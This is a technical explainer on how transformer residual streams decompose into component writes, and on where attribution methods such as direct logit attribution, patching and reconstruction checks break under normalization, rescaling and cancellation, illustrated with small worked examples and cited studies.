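# When the Residual Stream Is Not a Clean Sum of Component Outputs

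## The additive residual stream and the methods that depend on it

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's outputs by studying the computations inside it. Most of their work concerns transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and much of it relies on the fact that a transformer builds up a vector by repeated addition. This lets a researcher list everything that was added to the vector and ask how much each item contributed to the output. The breakdown is exact for the plain designs that early interpretability work studied, but many newer models change how the additions happen. An analysis meant for the plain design will often still run on these models but fail silently, returning plausible but wrong numbers without raising an error.

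### From tokens to a sum

A language model first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. It then keeps one vector per token position, called the hidden state, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, or layers. GPT-3 has 96 blocks. A block usually has an attention part and an MLP part.

Attention moves information between positions using several heads. Each head computes weights over the current token and the tokens before it, uses them to average vectors that it computes from those tokens, and outputs the result at the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result (a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last block, the model multiplies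 the hidden state by an output matrix with one row per token in its vocabulary. The resulting scores are the logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities for the next token.

Each of a block's two parts computes a vector and adds it to the hidden state rather than replacing it. Researchers call the hidden vector at each position the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A component is any part of the network that researchers treat as making its own contribution, such as a head or an MLP. Its write is the vector that the network actually adds to the stream for that component. In the plain design, a component's output and its write are the same.

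Components do not read the stream raw. A normalization step first divides the vector by a measure of its size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. (LayerNorm, the older variant, also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias; RMSNorm does neither.) In a pre-norm model this step acts only on the copy that a component reads, and the component's output enters the stream untouched. Let h_0 be the embedding at some position, a_l and f_l the attention and MLP writes of block l, and m_l the stream between the two. Block l then computes:

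```
a_l = Attn_l( norm(h_(l-1)) )      attention also reads earlier positions
m_l = h_(l-1) + a_l
f_l = MLP_l( norm(m_l) )
h_l = m_l + f_l = h_(l-1) + a_l + f_l
```

Applying the last line to every block from the first to the L-th gives the pre-norm sum:

```
h_L = h_0 + Σ (a_l + f_l),   l = 1 ... L
```

This view of the stream goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which described it as the original embedding plus the output of all previous layers. The paper also showed that the attention term a_l is exactly the sum of its heads' writes. Textbook descriptions stack the results of all heads into one long vector and multiply it by one output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one piece per head, multiplying each head's result by its piece, and adding the products gives the same answer.

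Elhage and colleagues analyzed models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Their main derivation ignored normalization, which they added back in an appendix. Subtracting the mean and applying the gain are fixed operations that can be folded into the neighbouring weights, leaving only the division by a scale that varies with the input. They treated that division as a variable reweighting of the terms, and conceded that it makes paths through different layers hard to compare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the sum with MLPs included and handles normalization the same way.

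### Reading the output off the stream

The logit lens applies the model's final norm and output matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer, which shows the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. The method relies on a direction in the stream meaning roughly the same thing at layer l as at the end, but it does not need a list of writes. The sum makes this shared meaning plausible because h_l is one of the terms that add up to h_L, but later blocks can read one direction and convert it into another. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the lens failed to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it seemed to work, drift in how layers represent features made the output hard to interpret.

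The tuned lens addresses this by learning a separate linear map and offset for each layer. A more recent variant, the Jacobian lens, uses the average derivative of the final stream with respect to the intermediate one to estimate how a change at layer l would affect the final stream. Barez and colleagues note that the Jacobian lens gives noisy readings in early layers. They also note that the logit and tuned lenses show what one can recover from the stream, which may not be what the model uses.

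Direct logit attribution works on the parts of the stream instead of the running total. Let u be the output matrix's row for some token, with the final norm's gain folded in, and let ρ be the size by which the final norm divides. The logit is u·h_L / ρ, and because a dot product distributes over a sum:

```
logit = ( u·h_0 + Σ u·a_l + Σ u·f_l ) / ρ
```

Each write to the residual stream contributes one term to a token's logit. To compare two tokens, one uses the difference between their rows of the output matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) derives this decomposition from the linearity of the output matrix alone. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) extends it to individual layers, heads and source tokens, so that each earlier token has its own direct contribution through each head.

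The method needs a complete list of writes, each recorded as the vector that entered the stream, and a single ρ from the full run for all terms. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) held ρ fixed in this way and got a total 0.04 logits above the exact difference of 4.31. Even when the total is exact, the output row reproduces the logit but is not the direction to which the logit is sensitive, because the final norm discards the stream's length, as *READ* (2026) points out for video models.

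Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used direct logit attribution on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 36 blocks of 32 heads, giving 1,189 terms at each position. Their prompts listed twelve sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" and asked for the label of a thirteenth. The model's margin in favour of the right label averaged 0.68 nats (units of natural-log probability). Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 of this, attention in layers 21–29 contributed 0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. The recorded terms matched the model's margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats, whereas the corresponding error in *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) was at most 0.0001.

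### A worked example in two dimensions

A small example model has one block, a two-dimensional stream and no normalization. The embedding is (1, 0). Attention adds (1, 2) from an earlier token, making the stream (2, 2). The MLP has a single neuron, which subtracts 1 from the second coordinate of the stream and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here the neuron outputs 1, and the MLP adds that output times (3, −1) to the stream. The output direction for the token of interest is (1, 1).

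| Term | Vector | Projection onto (1, 1) | Share of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 17% |
| Attention write | (1, 2) | 3 | 50% |
| MLP write | (3, −1) | 2 | 33% |
| Final stream | (5, 1) | 6 | 100% |

Each share here is between 0 and 1 because all three projections are positive. In real models, the projections often have mixed signs, and a single term can then be larger than the total.

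Direct logit attribution attributes 3 of the 6 logits to the attention write. If we delete the write and rerun the rest of the model, the MLP reads (1, 0), its neuron stays at zero, and the logit falls to 1. This is a drop of 5 rather than 3, because the MLP's 2 logits also depended on the attention write.

### Changing the computation

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, as above, or with the component's average output over a set of prompts. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run, usually on a prompt that differs in one respect, and measures the change in the model's output. If a second prompt makes the attention head in the example write (1, 1), patching in that vector turns the neuron off and lowers the logit by 3, to 3, although the direct projections of the two writes differ by only 1.

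Neither method needs the residual stream to be a clean sum, because both re-run the real network, so every downstream nonlinearity responds as it would in practice. Both do need a sensible replacement value, and they need the hook, the code that records or replaces a tensor at a chosen point in the forward pass, to sit where the component's influence leaves it. Gao and Gao tried to show that 67 heads they had identified, together with the late MLPs, were enough to label the query, by replacing the output of every other head at that position. When they used averages over ordinary text as the replacement, the margin fell from +1.13 to −0.79 on one kind of label, and a random set of heads did no worse. Those averages were so far from the heads' usual outputs on these prompts that the test could not distinguish a good set of heads from a bad one. Using averages over matched prompts restored the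 difference between the identified heads and a random set.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) observes that direct logit attribution misses a component's effects through later layers, which makes it least useful for early components. Patching captures both direct and indirect effects but takes more compute, because it needs a separate forward pass for each component.

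Path patching restricts the replacement to the connection from one component to another. In the example, removing the attention write from the MLP's input but leaving it in the final stream lowers the logit from 6 to 4, so this connection contributes 2 logits. Removing the write from the final stream while holding the MLP at its recorded output lowers the logit by 3. In this example, the two effects add up to the 5 logits of the full ablation. Path patching requires the receiving component's input to be a sum in which the sender's write is one term, and the researcher has to know which components read from which. A mistake about these connections distorts the result even if every write is correct.

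Gao and Gao ran a larger version of this experiment. They patched the outputs of twenty upper-layer heads, which they call readers, from a twin prompt of the opposite class into the original run. This changed the margin by −1.08 nats, compared with −1.80 for the whole difference between the prompts. When they also held the inputs of the attention heads in the last six layers at their original values, the effect shrank to −0.81, and when they held the inputs of the late MLPs as well, it shrank to −0.39. So about a third of the readers' effect reached the logits directly, and the rest passed through later components, to which direct logit attribution assigns it. In Llama-3.2-3B, holding the same inputs fixed did not reduce the effect. Two models of similar size and general design can therefore route the same computation differently, and the sum alone would not reveal the difference.

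### Additive but not linear

The pre-norm sum does not make the final stream a linear function of the input. Each f_l is a nonlinear function of a stream that contains the earlier writes, and each attention pattern also depends on those writes. The terms add up to the final stream in a given forward pass, but changing one term also changes the later terms that depend on it.

In the undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt argues against reading too much into the architecture's additivity. Adding a vector v to the stream at some layer, as researchers do in steering to change a model's behaviour, also changes every later write, so the total change in the final stream is not just v. In the two-dimensional example, adding (0, 1) before the MLP reads the stream would raise the logit from 6 to 7 if the other terms stayed fixed, but the neuron's output doubles, so the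 logit rises to 9.

Hewitt also argues that being a sum over layers is an easy condition to meet. Even a network with no residual connections is a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight one on the last layer and zero on the rest. He concludes that linearity can't justify the logit lens or steering in advance, and that both have to be judged by their results.

This seems right for the methods he names, which assume something about how the stream behaves between a middle layer and the end. Direct logit attribution is easier to justify, because it makes a claim only about the last step, and Hewitt accepts that predictions are log-linear in the final layer. His formulas also differ from the pre-norm design in that the sum over contributions omits the embedding and the MLP ends in a norm. Because of that norm, he denies that the MLP's write is linear even in its own neurons. In a pre-norm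 model without it, the write is exactly a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, plus a constant.

Tracing credit further back than the last step requires making the computation linear, usually by freezing part of it. A frozen coefficient is an input-dependent quantity, such as an attention weight or a norm's scale, held at its recorded value. Elhage and colleagues introduced the idea as a thought experiment in which they run the model once to save the attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns imposed. In a model with only attention layers, and ignoring normalization, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens. In a model with MLPs, the nonlinear function inside each MLP would keep the computation from being linear, so later methods freeze that too.

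Freezing the neuron makes the attribution computable, but it also changes the result. If the neuron in the example is frozen in its "on" state, it always outputs the second coordinate minus 1. Its contribution of 2 to the logit then splits into 0 from the embedding, 4 from the attention write and −2 from the constant. In total, the attention write gets 3 + 4 = 7, the embedding 1 and the constant −2, which again sum to 6. The attention write has now scored 3 for its direct contribution, 5 under ablation and 7 with the neuron frozen, and all three are calculated correctly. Ablation gives 5 rather than 7 because the real neuron's output stops at zero when the attention write is removed, while the frozen neuron's output would fall to −1 and lower the logit further.

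Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested how closely a frozen account of this kind matches the results of intervention. Their method assumes a pre-norm model, holds attention weights and neuron activations at their forward-pass values, and passes credit backward from a logit to the input tokens. Across Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, its scores for how strongly components feed later layers ranked the components much as ablation did (within-layer rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96).

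In a test using a task where a model must name the right person in a sentence, first-layer components received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task, while components that earlier patching work had shown to matter lost credit when the task was absent. The scheme also splits a head's credit equally among its query, key and value inputs. This split is a convention that the architecture does not dictate, although Chen and colleagues found their results stable under other choices. Not every backward method keeps the total exact. Jantsch and colleagues approximate softmax instead of freezing it, which makes the gradient more stable but means the scores no longer add up.

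Attribution graphs apply frozen coefficients to smaller units. Each node is a feature, a direction in the model's activations that ideally corresponds to one recognizable concept, and each edge gives the linear influence of one feature on another for a particular prompt. In the version that Barez and colleagues describe, a trained substitute made of such features replaces the MLPs, and the method fixes the attention patterns and the denominators of the norms. An edge is then meaningful only if the source feature's write reaches the target through additions and frozen linear maps, and if the substitute approximates the original MLPs well.

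Freezing attention patterns can hide what one wanted to know. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was given text about a visit to Aunt Sally and completed a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. This edge was correct but explained very little, because it didn't show why the model attended to that token. They write that for many prompts this gap "renders attribution graphs useless".

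The remedy from Kamath and colleagues uses the sum a second time. Before softmax, an attention score is a product of the stream at two positions, so writing each stream as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features. In the Aunt Sally case, the important pairs involved a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed this feature from what the relevant heads matched against, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. The linear account does not cover the competition between positions that softmax creates.

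### How an architecture can depart from the picture

There are five kinds of departure. Adding up the recorded writes will expose those that break the sum, but not those that leave the sum exact and break only an inference drawn from it.

- The network alters a write before adding it, for instance with a norm or a learned scale after the component, so a hook on the component's output records a different vector from the one that enters the stream.
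- The network rescales or mixes the stream itself, so an early write no longer reaches the end in its original form.
- The list of terms leaves one out, such as the write of a layer that attends to a second input, or an embedding that the model adds partway up.
- A term enters the sum correctly as a whole but does not split stably into parts, so the credit for one expert in a mixture-of-experts layer (an MLP divided into many specialized pieces) can depend on how the analyst divides the total.
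- The sum holds but the assumed wiring between components is wrong, as when a researcher traces a path from a block's attention to its MLP in a model that runs the two side by side.

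## Checking that recorded component outputs add up

A researcher can check whether a list of writes is complete by adding them up and comparing the total with the change in the residual stream. This reconstruction check needs only a forward pass and a few extra hooks.

### Within blocks and between them

For each block l and token position, the researcher records the vector entering the block (in_l), the vector leaving it (out_l) and the writes a_l and f_l. In the plain design in_l is h_(l-1) and out_l is h_l. The check then computes two relative errors, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector:

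```
within block l:     ‖ (out_l − in_l) − (a_l + f_l) ‖ / ‖ out_l − in_l ‖
between blocks:     ‖ in_(l+1) − out_l ‖ / ‖ out_l ‖
```

The within-block error is large if the model normalizes or rescales a component's output after the hook records it, if a component in the block writes to the stream but has no hook, or if the block rescales the stream itself. The between-block error is large if something changes the stream between blocks, such as code that adds image features or mixes several streams.

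Both comparisons are necessary because the final stream always satisfies this identity:

```
out_L = in_1 + Σ (out_l − in_l) + Σ (in_(l+1) − out_l)
               l = 1 ... L        l = 1 ... L−1
```

The pre-norm sum follows if every block's change equals its recorded writes, every gap between blocks is zero, in_1 is the embedding, and out_L is the final norm's input, so the researcher should check all four. Someone who records only the input to each block can still compare in_(l+1) − in_l with block l's writes. This comparison fails if the block's change doesn't match its writes or if there is a gap after the block, but it doesn't show which fault occurred.

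### Two faults in the small example

In the two-dimensional model from the previous section, attention wrote (1, 2) and the MLP wrote (3, −1), so the block changed the stream by (4, 1), a vector of length 4.12. The table shows the within-block comparison for correct hooks and for two faulty sets.

| Hooks | Sum of recorded writes | Discrepancy | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (4, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
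| Attention write missing | (3, −1) | (1, 2) | 0.54 |
| MLP output recorded before the model halves it | (7, 0) | (−3, 1) | 0.77 |

With the attention write missing, direct logit attribution gives a total of 3 when the true logit is 6. In the last row, the MLP produces (6, −2), which the model multiplies by 0.5 before adding. The attribution then assigns the MLP 4 logits instead of 2, for a total of 8. A chart of percentage shares would add up to 100% in either case.

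The discrepancy also helps to locate the fault. With the attention write missing, it equals the missing write. With the MLP output recorded too early, it is −0.5 times the recorded output, which points to a multiplier of 0.5. If the multiplier is the same for every token, it is probably a fixed number in the model's configuration, and if it changes from token to token, a norm is more likely. (A norm with a separate gain for each coordinate also changes the vector's direction, so the discrepancy will not be an exact multiple of anything recorded.)

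Neither row covers changes to the stream between blocks. If this block output (5, 1) and the model then added (0, 3) to the stream, the next block would read (5, 4). The within-block error would be zero for both blocks, but the between-block error would be 0.59.

### Vicidomini's check and its tolerance

Vicidomini (2026) included a reconstruction check in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a study of how 14 small language models represent whether a statement is true. The main data were 250 pairs of sentences, one true and one false, that differ in one word. Part of the study compared how well a sentence's truth could be read from attention's writes and from the MLP's, so it needed the right vectors for both.

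The code compared h_(l+1) − h_l with the sum of the two recorded writes and stopped the run if they disagreed, instead of just printing a warning. The check failed on one architecture until Vicidomini accounted for a multiplier in the model's configuration. It also exposed misplaced hooks on Gemma-2, where the median error was 0.94 until Vicidomini moved them. In the runs that passed, the median relative error was between 0.65 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.23 × 10⁻⁷.

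An error near 10⁻⁷ is about what rounding alone produces in float32, the 32-bit format the check used. Many models normally run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and there the check can fail even when every hook is correct. For example, if one coordinate of the stream is 100 and a block adds 0.3, the new value is stored as 100.5, because bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128. Subtracting the old value gives a change of 0.5, but the hook recorded about 0.3, so the relative error is 40%. In float32, the representable numbers near 100 are about 0.000008 apart, so the same error is at most about 0.001%.

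This is catastrophic cancellation. Subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers removes most of the digits they share but leaves the rounding error. As a rough rule, the error in the check is the format's rounding error times the ratio of the stream's size to the block's change. Rounding error is up to 6 × 10⁻⁸ in float32 and 0.4% in bfloat16, so if the stream is ten times as large as the change, the errors in the check can reach 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 4%. The ratio tends to be larger late in the network. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) explains that the stream in a pre-norm model is expected to grow as writes accumulate, which makes each later write smaller relative to the stream.

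The same arithmetic explains why Vicidomini judged a run by its median error over sentences and layers instead of its maximum. When a block adds almost nothing, the denominator of the relative error is close to zero. If the block in the example added 0.0001 to the coordinate at 100, rounding could produce a 4% error even in float32. Vicidomini attributed the inflated error of block 27 to a near-zero change in the stream and left that block out of the interpretation.

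The median can't detect a fault that affects fewer than half of the cases. If every fifth block in a model had an unrecorded write, the median would stay near 10⁻⁷. There is also some doubt about whether rounding explains the failure at block 27. That block is the last in a 28-block model numbered from zero, so the check would also fail there if the stream were recorded after the final norm instead of before it. Dividing the discrepancy by the length of the stream vector would distinguish the two explanations, because the result would be tiny for a rounding error but not for a misplaced recording. It seems safer to report the median for each block, together with the largest discrepancy relative to the stream.

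Checks on other architectures give similar figures. Mamba models are state-space models, which carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention. *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (2026) recomputed layer outputs from their recorded inputs and found relative errors of at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ for first-generation Mamba models and 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ for Mamba-2. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), a similar check agreed to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for Mamba-1 but only to 2–4 × 10⁻³ for a Mamba-3 implementation with bfloat16 inputs and outputs. These checks compared outputs directly rather than subtracting one large stream from another, so the lower precision increased the error even without cancellation.

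In float32 the exact tolerance hardly matters, because a threshold of 10⁻⁴ is far above typical rounding error and far below the 0.54 and 0.77 in the small example. In bfloat16, rounding can hide a missing write that makes up 1% of a block's change. But float32 takes twice as much memory as bfloat16, which Vicidomini gives as the reason the study stopped at models of about 3 billion parameters.

For a larger model, one can repeat the model's additions instead of subtracting. Adding the recorded a_l to in_l in bfloat16 and then adding f_l should reproduce out_l exactly, if the software performs the additions separately and in that order.

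### Test prompts have to use every input path

A reconstruction check covers only the computation that ran. If the (0, 3) in the small example came from an image, the check would pass on a text-only prompt because nothing would be added between the blocks. The researcher might then analyze prompts with images using a list of writes that is missing a term. The same can happen with a cross-attention layer that the model skips when there is no second input.

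The check should also cover all token positions, or at least some of each kind. Vicidomini read every state at the last token of a sentence, which suits a study of text. But in a model that adds image features only at the positions of image tokens, a check at the last token would pass even if the prompt contained an image.

The check is safest when it uses the same types of input as the planned analysis and runs the model the same way. If the analysis will use stored keys and values to generate text one token at a time, checking a single pass over the whole prompt does not test the code that does this. In a mixture-of-experts model, a short test set may also never activate some experts.

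### What a passed check leaves open

The check uses only the components' writes and the stream before and after each block, so it can't show what each component read. An MLP that read the stream before attention had written to it could still write (3, −1), and every number in the check would be the same. Phi-2, one of the models Vicidomini decomposed, has MLPs that read the stream this way because it runs attention and the MLP in parallel.

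The check also does not depend on how a researcher divides a write into smaller parts, so the total is unchanged if the hooks swap the outputs of two heads or record part of the MLP's write as attention's. Separately comparing the sum of the heads with the attention write would reveal a missing head, but not a swap. Vicidomini's two Granite models, which have mixture-of-experts layers, passed at 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, even though the models can route the two sentences of a pair to different experts.

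Finally, a correct list of terms can mislead readers about which components matter. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, measured how much each attention head contributed to the model's preference for the sign it had written. The heads' contributions always summed exactly to the attention layer's total. Late heads in Gemma had a direct contribution of zero, but ablating them on one type of problem changed the preference, because they acted through later MLPs.

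*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares components' direct contributions with the effects of patching them in two reward models, which score text and which developers use to train language models. A reward model's output is a single number that splits into one term per write, just as a logit does. For three pairs of responses per model, Nadaf ranked all 64 attention and MLP components by the size of their direct contribution and again by their patching effect. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other.

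On one pair, the last MLP had the largest direct contribution, at 5.60 reward units, while the first MLP had the largest patching effect, at 30.31. Six pairs are too few to estimate the size of the mismatch. Part of the mismatch follows from the design, since patching the first MLP at every position with activations from a different response is close to changing the text. Even so, the terms in Nadaf's decomposition, though exact by construction, did not show which components had large patching effects.

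### A write that later heads erase

The credit assigned to a component can be misleading even when the model's final stream is the plain sum of its writes. Elhage and colleagues noted that a transformer has many more neurons and head outputs than the stream has dimensions, and speculated that some components free up space by clearing what earlier ones wrote. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in GELU-4L, a small GPT-2-style model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional stream.

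They tracked each write through the network with a projection ratio, which measures how much of a vector b is present in a vector a:

```
PR(a, b) = a·b / ‖b‖²
```

The ratio is 1 if a contains b in full, 0 if a has no component along b, and −1 if adding a would cancel b exactly. On 300 samples of training text, the ratio between the stream and the output of one first-layer head rose to about 1 when the head added its output. It stayed there through the second layer and fell close to 0 after the attention part of the third layer. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of the first head's output, with the middle half of cases between 70% and 113%.

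To test whether the six heads were responding to that write, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from the value inputs of the third layer's heads (the vectors the heads copy from) and left everything else unchanged. This raised the ratio after the third layer's attention from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the heads reading the write.

In direct logit attribution, the write and its erasure are separate terms. If the first head adds 3 to a token's logit and the later heads remove 2.7, each term and the total are correct, but a researcher who looks only at the first head will overestimate its net effect. Janiak and colleagues measured both contributions to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens, at every position in 30 samples. For the later heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on the first head's write. The two contributions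 had a correlation of −0.702 and a fitted slope of −0.613, so on average the later heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent effect.

The cancellation is hard to see in an ordinary attribution chart. The original forum post about the work, *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, also reports that the correlation for the later heads' entire output was only −0.159. Its explanation is that these heads probably do other things too.

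The adversarial examples are four prompts built around tokens whose output directions align with what the first head writes. One prompt is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model favors "bottom" over "top" by 1.07 logits, and direct logit attribution gives the first head significant credit for this preference. But the head's credit stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text across 300 trials. Four other heads with high credit on these prompts lost much of it in the same test.

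Janiak and colleagues conclude that the first head does not directly contribute to these predictions. The patching result alone would not establish this, because a head that favoured "bottom" by a fixed amount on every input would pass the same test. The erasure is stronger evidence, because it shows that little of the fixed amount usually remains. They also caution that they studied a single head in a single model.

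### Later evidence from larger models

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* called the evidence for this kind of removal in a small transformer convincing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later found writes that partly cancel in larger models, but in a different pattern. It compared the directions of what different layers add to the stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers wrote partly against each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average, whereas in GELU-4L the erasing heads were two layers after the head they erased. The effect was absent in GPT-2, whose design GELU-4L follows.

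Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer writes candidate features and the next one removes those that do not fit the context. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested this by replacing a layer's write with a vector of the same length in a random direction and rerunning the next layer. In the six models with the clearest cancellation, the next layer's response to the random vector was strong enough to account for 55–70% of the cancellation. Its response to random vectors with the same statistics as the previous layer's writes was strong enough to account for 88–102%.

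They trace most of this response to gated MLPs, in which one quantity, the gate, controls how much of another each neuron passes on. A closed gate is usually slightly negative instead of zero, so some neurons write back a small negative multiple of whatever they read. Setting those negative values to zero in a single MLP raised the cosine similarities from −0.18 to −0.03 and from −0.22 to +0.03.

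The result is less clear for models with weak cancellation. These models met the criterion Dam and Gopalakrishnan had set in advance for refuting their claim that the effect is mostly unrelated to a write's content. They attribute this to how little cancellation there was to divide up. They also found that MLPs damp writes from two layers back almost as strongly as those from the previous layer, even though the average similarity at that distance is near zero. Comparing the directions of writes can therefore miss damping that other writes offset.

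Direct logit attribution overstates the effect of an early write whether later layers remove its content specifically or damp everything they read, so the cause makes little difference here. The typical amount removed does matter. In five of the models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, the next layer removed a net 14–24% of the previous layer's write, excluding each layer's average write and a few unusually large coordinates. That is far less than the 90.7% in GELU-4L, but it counts removal by only one later layer.

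Janiak and colleagues recommend testing on varied prompts with different correct next tokens, so that a fixed contribution averages out, and using activation patching alongside direct logit attribution. Adding the projection ratio to a reconstruction check takes little extra compute, since it uses the same recorded vectors.

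## Normalization and scaling between a component and the stream

Norms and multipliers can act on a component's output before it enters the residual stream, or on the stream itself.

### Five update rules

Let F be an attention layer or an MLP, h the stream before it, and N a norm with its own learned gain. The common designs update the stream as follows:

```
pre-norm              h  ←  h + F( N(h) )
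sandwich norm         h  ←  h + N_out( F( N_in(h) ) )
output-only norm      h  ←  h + N_out( F(h) )
post-norm             h  ←  N( h + F(h) )
residual multiplier   h  ←  h + λ F( N(h) )
```

Llama and Qwen models are pre-norm. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use the sandwich norm (the configuration in *Gemma3 4B* switches on an output norm for both attention and the MLP). OLMo 2 normalizes only component outputs, BERT and similar encoders are post-norm, and IBM's Granite models are pre-norm with a residual multiplier. In every design except post-norm, the final stream is still the embedding plus one vector per component, so the pre-norm sum holds as long as a_l and f_l stand for the vectors after any output norm or multiplier.

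Developers add output norms mainly to keep training stable. *Peri-LN* (2025), whose title is another name for the sandwich design, analyzed the gradient at the last layer when some activations are very large. The gradient can explode in a pre-norm model and vanish in a post-norm one, while an output norm keeps it bounded.

The names of these designs are unreliable. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) defines Peri-LN as normalizing both inputs and outputs, then lists OLMo 2 as an example, although OLMo 2 has no input norms. Vicidomini calls OLMo 2 post-norm, but also splits its stream into additive attention and MLP writes, a split that would fail the reconstruction check if the model normalized the stream after each addition. The update equation in the model's code is a safer guide than the name.

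### Misplaced hooks on Gemma-2

Vicidomini's usual hooks record the outputs of the attention and MLP modules, which is correct for Qwen and Llama. On Gemma-2, they caused the median reconstruction error of 0.94 mentioned earlier, barely better than the error of 1 that would result from recording nothing. Recording the outputs of the two output norms instead reduced the error to 8.0 × 10⁻⁸.

Without the check, this error would have gone unnoticed, because the module outputs have the same shape as the vectors written to the stream, and direct logit attribution would have run on them normally. But it would have weighted each component by the length of its raw output, which the norm discards before the output reaches the stream.

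Module names make this mistake easier because `post_attention_layernorm` refers to different norms in different models. In the reference code for Gemma 2, it is attention's output norm, but in Llama and Qwen it is the MLP's input norm, which runs after attention. A script that hooks this module on Llama records a normalized copy of the whole stream and mislabels it as attention's write. Vicidomini's code therefore doesn't rely on the name and checks for norms both before and after the MLP. This rule identifies a sandwich norm but would miss OLMo 2, which has a norm after the MLP but none before it.

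Once the hooks are in place, one can still divide the attention write among heads and source tokens. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) works this out for Gemma 2. In the notation below, x_j is the stream at token j, A is a head's attention weight, o_i is the combined output of all heads before the output norm, rms is the root mean square of a vector's entries, and * multiplies entry by entry:

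```
a_i = (1+γ_out) * Σ  A_ij^h · ( (1+γ_in) * x_j ) W_V^h W_O^h / ( rms(x_j) · rms(o_i) )
                 over source tokens j and heads h
```

Gemma stores each gain as a difference from 1, so the gain itself is 1+γ. The paper gathers both gains into a single factor at the front, but they are vectors, so one has to act before the head's matrices and the other after them. The terms add up exactly because rms(o_i) comes from the full run and is the same for every term.

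### Interventions in front of an output norm

RMSNorm maps a zero vector to zero, so replacing a module's output with zero completely removes its contribution to the residual stream, even if the hook is placed before the norm. Vicidomini's zero-ablations therefore worked on Gemma-2 without changes.

Other interventions have different effects when applied to the module's output than when applied to the write. Halving the module's output has almost no effect on the write, because the output of an RMSNorm does not depend on the length of its input, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. Replacing the module's output with its average over many prompts and then normalizing gives a different vector from the average write. If the output norm is a LayerNorm with a learned bias, it still adds that bias to the stream when the module's output is zeroed.

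Removing one head also changes what the other heads contribute. Suppose two heads output (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their sum has an RMS of 3.54, so with a gain of 1, the normalized output written to the stream is (0.85, 1.13). Without the second head, the RMS falls to 2.12 and the normalized output becomes (1.41, 0). An attribution with the scale frozen assigns the second head a contribution of 1.13 along the output direction (1, 1). But removing that head lowers the dot product with (1, 1) by only 0.57, because the first head's contribution grows from 0.85 to 1.41.

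### Splitting an MLP write into gate, value and norm

In a gated MLP, each neuron multiplies its gate by a second quantity, the value. Vicidomini wanted to know which of the two made the MLP's write differ between a true sentence and its false twin. Let t be the direction that separates true from false, and let w be t carried back through the output gain and the MLP's last matrix. Then:

```
x        =  W_down ( gate * val )            MLP output before the output norm
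s        =  1 / rms(x)
P        =  w · ( gate * val ),   w = W_down^T ( (1+γ) * t )
t·write  =  s · P
```

Writing Δ for the difference between the two sentences and mean for their average, the difference in the write along t is exactly:

```
  mean(s) · w·( Δgate * mean(val) )          gate term
+ mean(s) · w·( mean(gate) * Δval )          value term
+ Δs · mean(P)                               norm term
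```

The three terms matched the recorded writes on Gemma-2 to within 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. In a pre-norm model the norm term is zero, so the split has only two terms.

The norm term can be as large as the others. Suppose an MLP has one neuron, its output has an RMS equal to gate times value, and w is 1. If the gate is 3 on the true sentence and 1 on the false one, and the value is 2 on both, then P is 6 on the true sentence and 2 on the false one. The norm divides each P by itself, so both writes are 1. The gate term is 1.33, the value term is 0 and the norm term is −1.33. Leaving out the norm term would attribute a difference of 1.33 to the gate, even though the writes are equal. With thousands of neurons, the cancellation is usually partial.

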